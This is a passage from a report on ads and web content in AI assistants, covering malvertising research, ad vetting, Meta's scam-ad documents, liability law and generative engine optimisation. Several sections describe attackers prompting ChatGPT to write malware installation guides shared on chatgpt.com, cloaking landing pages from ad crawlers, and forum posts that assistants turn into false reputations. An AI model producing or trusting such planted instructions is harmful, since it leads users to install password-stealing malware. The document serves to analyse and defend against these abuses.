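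The statement is guidance, so the FTC still has to bring cases. It has brought them over infomercials presented as independent programmes. With search engines, it has mostly sent letters, in 2002 and 2013. The shading on ads disappeared after the 2013 letter.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is more specific. As Solarova and colleagues explain, Article 26 requires online platforms to let users identify each ad, the company behind it, who paid for it and the main criteria used to target it. The student would therefore see a label and the main reasons they were shown the ad. Platforms must also explain how users can change the targeting criteria.

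But Article 26 applies only to online platforms, which the act defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. A social network qualifies, but an assistant that writes a private answer for one person may not. The act treats search engines as a separate category. It also defines advertisements narrowly, as content that a platform is paid to promote. That would leave out a magazine's affiliate links, an article that a brand paid a publisher to write, and an assistant's preference for its owner's products.

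A narrow definition of advertising can miss a lot of targeted promotion, as a study of TikTok found. Solarova and colleagues ran three pairs of automated accounts there for ten days. In each pair, one account posed as a minor and the other as an adult with the same interests. The DSA forbids platforms to target ads at minors by profiling them, and the ads TikTok sold showed no sign of such targeting. But influencers' paid posts and brands' own promotions, which fall outside the DSA's definition, closely matched the minors' interests, and unlabelled posts matched them most closely.

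EU consumer law fills part of the gap, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to businesses whether or not anyone paid the platform. It bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content, and it bans sellers from posing as ordinary consumers, as the laptop maker's employee does in the forum. A 2019 amendment also requires search results to clearly disclose paid ads and payments for a higher ranking. An assistant's list of recommended laptops looks much like search results, but a court might have to decide whether the rule covers it.

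Several proposals published in 2026 call on regulators to apply these principles explicitly to assistants. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* recommends that policymakers make clear that undisclosed commercial influence on a generated answer can be deceptive marketing. *Advertising Will Change AI*, published in June, calls for unmistakable separation of ads, outside audits of whether answers are independent, and public ad archives like those the DSA requires. The essay cites no case that a regulator has brought over an ad in an assistant's answer.

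## How malicious advertising reaches people

Malvertising is the use of paid advertising to deliver malware, phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or card numbers) or fraud. Even a clear sponsored label doesn't protect people from it. Malvertising is much older than AI assistants, and most of what researchers know about it comes from banner and search ads.

### From the buyer to the victim

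Suppose the student has now bought her laptop, and a criminal wants her to install a fake driver update. The criminal first needs an account with a company that sells ads. They can open one under a false name, rent or buy one that has already passed identity checks, or break into an honest business's account. Then they write an ad and bid for space.

A search engine sells the ad space on its own pages, so the ad can go straight to the student. Banner ads on other websites often take a longer route. The website's owner, called the publisher, gives part of the page to an ad network, which matches publishers with advertisers. While the page loads, the network may fill the space itself or resell it to another network, which can resell it again. Each reseller directs the student's browser to the next company in the chain. More redirects may follow before she reaches the landing page, which has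 a download button, a login form or the number of a fake helpline.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, reconstructed one such chain from the summer of 2011. It began on the home page of a free games site, whose ad code contacted Google's ad service and then DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange. DoubleClick referred the browser to a smaller ad network, which the attackers had set up under a name one letter different from a legitimate company's. This network displayed an ordinary picture ad and, without the visitor clicking on it, also sent the browser through another site to a fake virus scanner that offered malware as a fix.

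One malicious advertising campaign reached the pages of 65 publishers in two months. The attackers rotated through more than 24 ad networks, 16 redirecting sites and 84 fake scanners. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites, caught 4 of the redirecting sites, 11 of the scanners and none of the ad networks.

Responsibility becomes unclear at the first resale. The games site dealt with a reputable ad company but not with the attackers. That company had passed the ad space to a partner, and a partner can send its ad directly to the visitor's browser without submitting it to anyone further up the chain. Each company knows who it bought from and who it sold to, and can blame the next one. The attackers may not have been a single group either, since registration records suggested that different people owned the ad networks and the fake scanners.

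A hijacked or rented account hides the culprit at the start of the chain as well, because the advertiser on record isn't the person who wrote the ad.

### Measuring the trade in malicious ads

Li and colleagues measured how common such chains were by having 12 virtual machines visit the home pages of the 90,000 most popular websites every three days from June to September 2011. They recorded every redirect and checked the addresses with Safe Browsing and Microsoft's Forefront scanner, finding malicious addresses on the ad paths of 286 home pages.

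The malicious paths averaged 8.11 addresses, compared with 3.59 for ad paths in general, and 64% of them passed through more than one ad network. DoubleClick appeared on 101 of the 938 distinct malicious paths but linked directly to a malicious address on only 8. Its own customers were therefore a smaller problem than its partners' customers. Resale explains only part of the extra length, because the attackers also added their own redirecting sites.

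Malicious domains lasted about three days on average, but a campaign could continue for months, so anyone blocking one domain at a time was always behind. Later research, such as Vadrevu and Perdisci's *What You See Is Not What You Get* (2019), aimed to find and track whole campaigns.

In *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (2014), Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues studied whether some ad networks were more likely than others to serve malicious ads. Over three months they collected 673,596 different ads from popular, obscure and randomly chosen websites, and from pages that had previously behaved maliciously. They ran the ads' code in an emulated browser and checked the domains against 49 blacklists. If an ad tried to install software, they sent the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans it with dozens of antivirus products.

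At some networks more than a third of the ads were malicious. The larger networks generally filtered better, but one that served almost 3% of all the ads also served a significant share of the malicious ones. Resale chains that ended in a harmless ad had at most 15 auctions, while those that ended in a malicious ad had as many as 30, although only 2% of malicious ads came from chains longer than 15. Well-known networks took part in the early auctions of these long chains. The last auctions were typically among networks that the study had caught serving malicious ads, perhaps because those networks got the space only when larger companies had failed to fill it.

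Visiting well-known websites gave people little protection. The 10,000 most popular sites displayed 76.6% of all the ads and 82.3% of the malicious ones.

For *Towards Measuring and Mitigating Social Engineering Software Download Attacks*, Nelms, Perdisci and colleagues (2016) monitored a university network with tens of thousands of users for two months. Whenever someone downloaded a Windows program, the researchers' system saved the web traffic from the preceding few minutes so that they could retrace the person's route to it. After removing most software updates, they had 13,762 downloads. They grouped similar downloads, examined samples by hand, and concluded that deception had led to 2,004 of the downloads.

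Ads on websites started 80.6% of these deceptive downloads, and ads beside search results another 7.3%. Unpaid search results and links people had posted on websites accounted for the rest. Two "low-tier" ad networks delivered a large share of the attacks. Seven years later, *TRIDENT* (Yang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) still described attackers using such networks.

The 2,004 downloads varied in harm. Almost half were free programs bundled with adware or other unwanted software, which is often more of a nuisance than a theft. About 41% involved a fake update or a plug-in the person supposedly needed, often to watch a video.

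Nelms and colleagues found only 26 downloads in which a browser attack installed software without deceiving anyone. In Li's 2011 crawl, such attacks affected 168 of the 286 infected pages. Criminals seem to have moved from exploiting browsers to persuading people, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because Li's crawler never clicked on an ad and so would have missed much of the activity that relied on persuasion.

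### Search ads in 2025 and 2026

Search ads are well suited to persuasion because they appear just after a person has typed what she wants. *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads* (Dekker, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured abuse of these ads on Google. Dekker's software searched for 605 brand names, each combined with a word such as "login" or "support", and followed the ads to their landing pages. It collected 52,946 ads in 24 days.

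Six automatic checks flagged 4,160 of the ads, or 7.9%. But 3,781 of these came from affiliates who advertised on a brand's name to earn commission on customers who were already looking for that brand. The brand loses money this way, but the customer loses nothing. Dekker counted 135 ads for phishing pages and 32 for fake support lines. Some of the fake support ads led to the real website of a company such as Facebook or Microsoft, where the scammers had made their own phone number appear.

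The average doesn't show how much searches differ. For the antivirus maker McAfee, one check flagged 79 of 774 ads because several security companies considered the landing domain malicious. For DMarket, a marketplace for video-game items, another check flagged 49 of 546 ads because the ad displayed one address and led to a different one. The student's risk therefore depends heavily on which company she looks up.

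Even when Google sells an ad and shows it on its own results page, with no reseller to blame, it can be hard to find out who bought the ad. Dekker found people offering to rent out verified advertiser accounts, including some accounts that appeared often among the ads he flagged.

Search has also become a common route to ClickFix attacks, in which the victim follows instructions to run a harmful command on their own computer. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), a report by the security company Push Security, says that people reach four in five of these attacks through search results rather than email. The figure comes from the company's own data and covers unpaid results as well as ads, so it can't show how many of the attacks began with an ad.

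### Why the estimates differ

The shares in these studies range from 0.3% to almost 15%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share they classed as malicious or abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Home pages of popular websites | 286 of 90,000 (0.3%) |
| Zarras and colleagues | Different ads on websites | 6,601 of 673,596 (1.0%) |
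| Nelms and colleagues | Program downloads, without most updates | 2,004 of 13,762 (14.6%) |
| Dekker, all abuse | Google ads on searches for brands | 4,160 of 52,946 (7.9%) |
| Dekker, phishing and fake support only | The same ads | 167 of 52,946 (0.3%) |

The 14.6% can't be used to estimate how many ads are malicious, because the data doesn't include people who saw an ad and downloaded nothing. The two rows from Dekker's thesis show how much the figures depend on the definition of abuse.

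The choice of sample also affects the measured rate. Dekker cites a 2024 study by Musteata and colleagues that found 513 malicious ads among about 10,000 search ads, or roughly 5%. That study covered only 50 well-known brands, which are attractive to impersonate, while Dekker's 605 included start-ups. Zarras and colleagues deliberately included websites with a bad record, which probably raised their figure.

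The result also depends on the detector. Li and colleagues built one that looked for suspicious patterns in the redirects, and it caught 15 times as many cases as the two commercial scanners together. Dekker used VirusTotal and had to choose how many security companies must call a domain malicious before he flagged an ad. At a threshold of one, he would have flagged 2,435 ads, but 48 of the 50 he sampled were false alarms. At five, he flagged 84 ads and found no false alarms. Cloaking also lowers the count in any study that uses a crawler, because a criminal's site may show the crawler a harmless page.

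There is therefore no single rate to apply to ads in assistants. But even a low rate can do a lot of damage on a popular service. When Yahoo's website carried malicious ads for a few days around New Year 2014, they probably infected about 27,000 computers an hour, according to an estimate that Zarras and colleagues cite.

### A malicious ad in Bing Chat

Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot, in February 2023 and soon put ads in it. That September, the security company Malwarebytes described a test of the chatbot in *Malicious ad served inside Bing's AI chatbot* (2023). Its researchers asked where to download Advanced IP Scanner, a program for network administrators. Hovering over the first sentence of the answer opened a box with two links. The top link was an ad with a small "Ad" label, and the one below it was the program's official site.

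The ad led to a copy of the official site, where the installer contained a malicious script. The attacker had broken into the ad account of a legitimate Australian business and used it to create this ad and another aimed at lawyers.

The answer may have been sound, and its text did not include the ad, but the ad opened from one of its sentences, where readers would expect to find the source. Malwarebytes thought users could easily miss the label and mistake the ad for an ordinary result.

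The attacker may not have targeted the chatbot, because Bing Chat showed some of the same ads as ordinary Bing searches. Google and Microsoft still reuse existing campaigns this way, so a malicious search ad could reach an assistant's users without extra effort by the attacker. Malwarebytes reported the ads to Microsoft and didn't identify any victims.

### Shared conversations written by attackers

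ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok let users publish a conversation as a web page on the assistant's own site. In late 2025, attackers began using these pages as landing pages.

Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes paid Google ads that appeared when people searched for "chatgpt atlas", OpenAI's web browser. The ads linked to an installation guide on the real chatgpt.com. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide, then removed the parts of the conversation that might look suspicious. Anyone who followed the guide installed AMOS, a program that steals passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and documents from Macs.

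A notice above the guide accurately described it as "a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous", and Kaspersky thought a careful reader would understand this. Others might see ChatGPT's name and not realize that "anonymous" meant a stranger had decided what the guide would contain.

*AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, by the security company Huntress, describes a Mac user who searched Google in December 2025 for how to clear disk space. Two links appeared above the ordinary results, one to a shared ChatGPT conversation and one to a shared Grok conversation. Both conversations contained polite, step-by-step instructions that included a harmful command and described it as safe. The user followed the ChatGPT version and infected the Mac with AMOS. Huntress investigators found the same kind of result for several similar searches.

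The accounts differ on whether the attackers paid for those positions. The Huntress report says they manipulated search rankings, which requires no ad, and at one point calls the results organic. But Jonathan Semon, one of the report's writers, mentioned a sponsored result when describing the case in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025). Google also told IT Brew that it had suspended the ad accounts linked to the campaigns. The victim in this case therefore probably arrived through an ad, while others may have come through unpaid results.

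Semon suggested that AI companies put a warning on shared conversations not to run commands or download anything from them. OpenAI didn't respond to IT Brew's questions. Responsibility is split here even without a resale, because Google sold the ad, OpenAI hosted the page, and someone else wrote the instructions.

### A fake outage on ChatGPT's domain

A wary reader might not trust a stranger's instructions to run a command. In May 2026, Maharaj described a version of the attack that didn't require running one. Attackers had used ChatGPT's ability to display web code to build a page on chatgpt.com that looked like a notice from OpenAI. They claimed the site was unavailable because of high traffic and offered a desktop app as the way to continue.

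The download button led from OpenAI's site to a close copy of its download page, which offered malware disguised as ChatGPT's desktop app. An automated scanner that visited the copy saw a virtual-reality company's website instead.

People at several of Push Security's customers reached the fake notice after searching for "chatgpt", "chatgpt free" or a misspelling of the name. Many presumably wanted to open ChatGPT, and a notice about heavy traffic would have seemed plausible. The main clue that it was fake was a pair of buttons at the top of the page, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", which a real outage notice wouldn't have.

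The researchers captured one of the search ads but had trouble getting others to appear, probably because the attackers showed them only in certain places or at certain times. The campaign was still active when the report came out on 29 May. It didn't involve a break-in at OpenAI, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* points out.

Maharaj also found shared Claude conversations that posed as a guide from "Apple Support" to installing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a victim of a similar fake Apple guide, who saw no misspelled address and no security warning from the browser. Checking the site's address, as people are often told to do, would have reassured them in these cases because the first page was on the AI company's domain.

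### A rented ad and a borrowed name

In all these campaigns, attackers bought an ad slot and used something people associate with an assistant. In Bing Chat, they used the layout of an answer. In the shared conversations, they used the assistant's domain and its familiar style of numbered, reassuring advice, and in the fake outage they also copied the look of an official notice. They didn't need to influence the model's answer to anyone else's question.

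It isn't clear how much hosting the malicious guides on chatgpt.com helped the attackers. Fake installers and updates fooled people long before chatbots existed, and nobody has compared how well the same guide works on chatgpt.com and on an unknown website. The reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and none includes an estimate of the total number of victims. They are good evidence that the method exists and has worked at least once, but not of how common it is.

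Nobody appears to have documented a malicious ad in ChatGPT's ad programme. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 used search ads that led to pages on ChatGPT's site, and these ads are easily confused with ads shown in ChatGPT. The programme is less than a year old, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that its ads are safe.

The chain has also been short for most of that time, because OpenAI has sold the space and shown the ads itself. Its deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused space could lengthen the chain. If those firms bring in ads from other companies' customers, OpenAI will depend partly on others' checks.

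## How ads are vetted and why bad ones pass

Ad vetting means the checks a platform makes on advertisers, ads and landing pages before and after an ad runs. To reach the student with a fake driver update, a criminal has to pass an identity check, a review of the ad and usually an inspection of the landing page, and then keep the ad running despite complaints from people who see it. Each check relies on something the criminal can rent, fake or change later.

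### Who is buying

A thorough identity check covers the advertiser's legal name, address and official documents. In 2020 Google announced that it would gradually verify every advertiser, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. Verified advertisers supplied 98% of the ads that Australians saw that year, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires only a user account from most advertisers. Opening one takes an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate.

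Much of what outsiders know about Meta's vetting comes from internal documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025, in stories reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents include a rare measurement of verification's effect. When Taiwan and Singapore made verification compulsory, Meta's tests showed that scam ads there fell by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scams fell by 96% and impersonation by 94%. But Taiwan also introduced fines, a scanning system and a complaints portal, so Meta's figure is probably the better guide to verification alone. Part of the drop was also displacement, because Meta's software showed the blocked ads more often in other countries.

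Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. The malicious ad in Bing Chat ran on the hijacked account of a real Australian business, which would have passed any identity check. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese ad market found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread and that some sellers used AI to forge documents. A Reuters reporter rented three ad accounts for a signup fee of $30 or less each, plus commission, after telling the sellers he intended to break Meta's rules.

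### Reading the ad

Software then checks the ad's words and images for forbidden products, false claims and misuse of other companies' names. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads as soon as they were submitted, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 ads safety report*. Google's software assembles these ads from an advertiser's headlines and descriptions.

Some malicious ads show no sign of fraud because the fraud is on the page they link to. An honest manufacturer would also write "Download the latest drivers for your laptop." Reviews also miss obvious fraud. The Reuters reporter's ads showed money raining down on a man at his computer and asked whether viewers wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The ads began running within 20 minutes and reached over 20,000 people. Meta's AI tools suggested livelier wording, including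 "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

Sometimes the rules are too narrow. Police in Singapore once sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided that only 23% of them broke its policies. They judged that the rest, including promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### Visiting the landing page

To see where an ad leads, the platform sends a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. Criminals respond with cloaking, which means showing different pages to different visitors. Any program that requests a page reveals its network address and normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. The criminal's server can check both, along with the visitor's approximate location and whether they seem to have clicked on the ad. It might then send a suspected reviewer to a shop that sells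 laptop bags and the student to the fake update. Cloaking is also why the automated scanner saw a virtual-reality company's site in the fake ChatGPT outage.

OpenAI checks the landing pages of ChatGPT's ads with a crawler called OAI-AdsBot. According to its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI may visit a submitted page to check whether it is safe and follows the rules, and may use the page's content to decide when the ad is relevant. Advertisers have to let the crawler in, and OpenAI asks them to exempt it from firewalls and from tests that block automated visitors, ideally by recognising its user-agent string.

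Without this, the many honest sites that block unfamiliar crawlers would fail the check. But a site that can recognise the crawler to let it in can also show it a different page from the one customers see. A platform can counter this by visiting again from a home internet connection, so that the visit looks like an ordinary customer's. OpenAI's guidance doesn't mention such visits, though the company would have good reason to keep them secret.

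The criminal can also submit a harmless page, get approval and then replace the page's contents. The link in the ad stays the same, so nothing in the ad itself prompts a new review. The platform therefore has to recheck the page often. In a 2011 crawl by Li and colleagues, malicious domains lasted about three days on average, so a weekly check would have missed many of them.

### New accounts and slow removals

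New advertisers have no record to judge them by, and many are bad. When Meta studied its newest advertisers in 2022, it found that seven in ten were advertising scams, illicit goods or products it considered "low quality". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. In 2023, Google began limiting how often certain ads from unfamiliar advertisers appear until those advertisers build up a good record. Limits like this make it harder to start again after a ban. They also make established accounts more valuable, which gives criminals another reason to rent or steal them.

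Established accounts can also receive gentler treatment. Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies. When its software flagged an ad bought through one of them, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to an internal Meta document, the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

User reports are the last check on a bad ad, and they come only after people have seen it, sometimes after they have lost money. According to a 2023 document, Facebook and Instagram users were filing an estimated 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had sent them private messages. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, though the rate for reports about ads may have been different.

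Penalties were lenient too. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Banned advertisers could open new accounts.

### What a good screen lets through

Even a very accurate screen lets some malicious ads through. Suppose advertisers submit 990,000 honest ads and 10,000 malicious ones. A screen that catches 95% of the malicious ads and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones will pass 500 malicious ads and block 9,900 honest ones. More than half of the 19,400 blocked ads are honest, which helps explain why platforms worry about blocking too much.

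The 500 malicious ads run alongside 980,100 honest ones and make up about 0.051% of the total. If every ad gets equal exposure, a billion impressions (single showings of an ad) would include about 510,000 malicious ones.

The table compares this screen with a stricter and a more lenient one, both invented.

| Malicious ads caught | Honest ads blocked | Malicious ads passed | Honest ads lost | Malicious impressions per billion |
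|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 990 | about 2,020,000 |
| 95% | 1% | 500 | 9,900 | about 510,000 |
| 99% | 5% | 100 | 49,500 | about 106,000 |

Moving from the middle screen to the strictest blocks 400 more malicious ads and 39,600 more honest ones, or 99 honest ads for each malicious one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whom each kind of mistake harms.

Treating exposure to bad ads as equal is a simplification, because it varies by user and by ad. According to Meta's documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system that personalises ads treats the click as a sign of interest. A bad ad that the platform removes within an hour gets fewer impressions than average.

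### The price of a mistake

Screening software usually estimates a probability *p* that an advertiser is fraudulent, and the company decides how high *p* must be before it acts. Let *C* be what the company loses by banning an honest advertiser and *F* what it loses by keeping a fraudulent one. Banning is the cheaper choice when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+F}$$

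Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Under this formula, that threshold is right for a company that loses 19 times as much from a wrongful ban (*C*) as from keeping a fraudster (*F*), though Meta may not have reasoned this way. A victim's losses affect the threshold only if they cost the platform something, for instance through fines, compensation or users who leave. The fraudster's ad spending lowers *F*, which raises the threshold. If the law made the platform pay enough for *F* to equal *C*, the threshold would fall to 50%.

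In its documents, Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that includes illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. It expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million.

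Advertisers who looked suspicious but fell below the 95% threshold had to pay more to win an auction. Meta's formula for these "penalty bids" isn't public, but the laptop auction described earlier shows how one might work. Advertiser A won that auction with a score of 2.0 against 1.8 and paid $3.60 a click. If the platform suspects A and cuts its score by 5%, to 1.9, A still wins but pays 1.8 / 0.475, or about $3.79. If the platform cuts the score by 20%, to 1.6, A loses. A penalty can keep some fraudulent ads off the page, but the platform earns more from those that remain, and they are no safer for the people who see them.

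Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to provide the lower figure he said Meta had later reached. He also denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit. He said that tests of penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. The documents contain plans to cut the 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

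Meta's handling of Chinese ads is the clearest sign that money, and not only technology, limited enforcement. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

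Several governments then sued Meta, including the US Virgin Islands in December 2025 and Santa Clara County in California. On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue, according to its Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. These suits rely at least partly on Reuters' reporting, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it.

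### Why removal counts mislead

Google reported in its *2025 Ads Safety Report* that it blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. It stopped over 99% of those ads before anyone saw them.

That percentage is a share of the 8.3 billion ads Google caught, so it doesn't account for the bad ads Google missed. In the same report, Google also claims more broadly to have blocked "over 99% of policy-violating ads" before they ran. It could know that only if it had a good estimate of the violations it missed, and the report doesn't contain one. Up to 1% of the ads it did catch, or 83 million, may have run before Google blocked them.

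Google classes 602 million of the 8.3 billion ads, about 7%, as most closely associated with scams. The total also includes 755 million that broke rules on personalised advertising and 373 million with trademark problems.

Changes in enforcement figures from year to year are also hard to interpret. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that Google blocked 63% more ads than in 2024 but suspended 36% fewer accounts. Google attributes the fall to greater precision and says it made 80% fewer incorrect suspensions, but criminals submitting more ads from fewer accounts could also explain it. Removals can also rise while more malicious ads get through. If a platform catches 9,500 of 10,000 malicious ads one year and 18,000 of 20,000 the next, its removals almost double, but the number it misses rises from 500 to 2,000.

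Measuring what got through requires investigating a random sample of the ads people saw, with precautions against cloaking. Meta's estimate of 15 billion a day covers ads that reached users, unlike Google's public totals, so comparing the two companies on these figures is unfair to Meta. Other evidence does favour Google, however. In April 2025, Meta's own staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google's.

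Public archives of ads can mislead as well. Meta's staff noticed that Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library, a public database of its ads, for signs of fraud. They repeated the regulators' likely searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Stone pointed out that this removed the ads from Meta's platforms too. But after the deletions, those searches no longer showed how common scams were among Meta's other ads.

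### Checks on ads beside an assistant

Google and Microsoft reuse search ads around their assistants and rely on the vetting that search ads get. The malicious ad in Bing Chat had passed that vetting. Google's safety report gives no separate figures for AI Overviews or AI Mode.

OpenAI has had to build its own checks. When it announced ads in January 2026, it ruled them out near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. This should keep a seller of miracle cures away from someone asking about an illness. It does little to stop the fake driver update, since laptop repairs aren't a sensitive topic. Deciding where the rule applies also takes some judgement, as WeightWatchers has advertised on ChatGPT and weight loss is at least close to health.

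Self-service buying makes vetting harder because anyone, including a criminal, can set up a campaign without dealing with a salesperson. ChatGPT gained roughly 10,000 new advertisers a week between late August and late October. Meta's experience suggests that new advertisers are the riskiest, though OpenAI's may be different. OpenAI doesn't reveal in its crawler guidance how many ads it rejects or how often it revisits approved pages.

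### Who pays when a fraudulent ad runs

In the United States, a platform's liability for an ad depends largely on who wrote it. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of content supplied by others, including paid ads. It doesn't cover content that the platform helped create.

On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, applied this distinction to two cases about fraudulent investment ads on Meta's platforms. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares the rulings. In *Suddeth*, financial advisers complained that fraudsters had used their likenesses and that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg dismissed the case because the tools were neutral and the scammers alone had chosen the lies. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the ads'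 text and images. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 to that claim, reasoning that Meta had created the language even if scammers had inspired it.

*Bouck* could matter to assistants. OpenAI's software may rewrite an advertiser's headline, Microsoft's writes a passage to introduce ads, and a Sponsored Agent generates everything it tells the customer. If other courts follow Seeborg, these companies could lose Section 230's protection for any false claims their models add. The ruling came from one trial court and concerned allegations not yet proved.

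Meta also argued in *Bouck* that software had reviewed the ads, so no employee had seen how suspicious they looked. Seeborg rejected this because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the judge skipped the hard question of when a company knows what its machines have detected. The question matters in practice because, under Meta's 95% threshold, its systems may have rated an advertiser 80% likely to be a fraud while the ads kept running.

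The investors lost anyway in June, when Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a federal law that bars most state-law class actions over false statements about securities. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. That law wouldn't bar the student's claim, since a fake driver update has nothing to do with shares, but she would still have to prove her case.

Stanciuc's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that the advisers in *Suddeth* filed an amended complaint and have since conceded that the impersonation took place only in private WhatsApp groups. In another case, Facebook users who lost money to fake ads are relying on the company's terms of service. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that the terms don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users.

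US regulators and lawmakers are considering stronger rules. The FTC (2026) announced on 24 September that it might extend its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies to cover platforms' role in promoting such scams. The SCAM Act, a Senate bill introduced in February, would require platforms to verify advertisers and take reasonable steps to prevent fraudulent ads (Digital Policy Alert, *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act (SCAM Act) was introduced to Senate*). Campaigners were still collecting signatures for the bill in October (Resistbot, *Congress*).

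Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. In late 2025 the European Commission asked Meta how it manages scam ads, and a spokesman told Reuters there were "doubts about compliance".

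New EU payment rules, which negotiators agreed on in November 2025, would go further. A platform that has been told about fraudulent content and fails to remove it would have to compensate banks that refund the victims. This would directly raise *F* in the formula above, but the rules have a long transition period and don't yet apply. Meta estimated in one internal analysis that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, many times the fines it expected.

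Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The platform that ran the ad pays nothing under this scheme. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest social networks and search engines to prevent fraudulent ads and take them down quickly, but this duty depends on a register of services and a code of practice from the regulator, Ofcom, whose timetable made enforcement before 2027 unlikely.

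Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is designed to put banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms under one set of duties. They would have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and could face fines of around A$50 million. The duties apply only to types of business that the government designates. For digital platforms, it planned to designate social media, direct messaging and paid search advertising, and it isn't obvious that an ad below a chatbot's answer fits any of these categories.

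## How unpaid web content gains the assistant's credibility

A criminal can publish a web page without the account and review that advertising requires, and an assistant may still find the page and repeat its claims. Honest businesses can use the same route, as can the many sellers who aren't criminals but aren't especially honest.

### From a forum post to a recommendation

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a page gets into an answer, based on how Bing Chat worked at the time. One model turns the user's question into simpler search queries. A search engine finds and ranks pages. A second model summarises each page, and a third writes a single answer from the summaries, with links to the sources. Assistants vary in the details, and some give the model the pages themselves instead of summaries.

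Suppose an employee of the laptop maker posts in a forum: "Honestly I LOVE my Larkfield, the battery goes forever!!! (ok yes I work there)". The summary might be "Users praise the Larkfield 14's battery life", and the student might then read that "the Larkfield 14 has a reputation for long battery life". (These quotations are invented.) Nobody told the models to deceive her, but they dropped the exclamation marks that might have made her suspicious, left out the poster's admission of working for the company, and turned one person's opinion into a reputation.

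### Writing for visibility

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web pages so that assistants use them more. Much of it is legitimate. If the maker publishes its battery tests in plain language, both the assistant and the student benefit.

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. They took 1,000 test questions, gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each, and had a model rewrite one of the five. They then measured how much of the answer cited that page, giving more weight to sentences near the top:

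$$\text{visibility of page } c = \frac{\sum_{s \text{ citing } c} |s|\; e^{-\text{pos}(s)/n}}{\sum_{\text{all } s} |s|}$$

Here |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, pos(*s*) is its position and *n* is the number of sentences. In a four-sentence answer, the first sentence counts for more than twice as much as a last sentence of the same length. The researchers rescaled the scores so that they add up to 100% across the sources for each answer.

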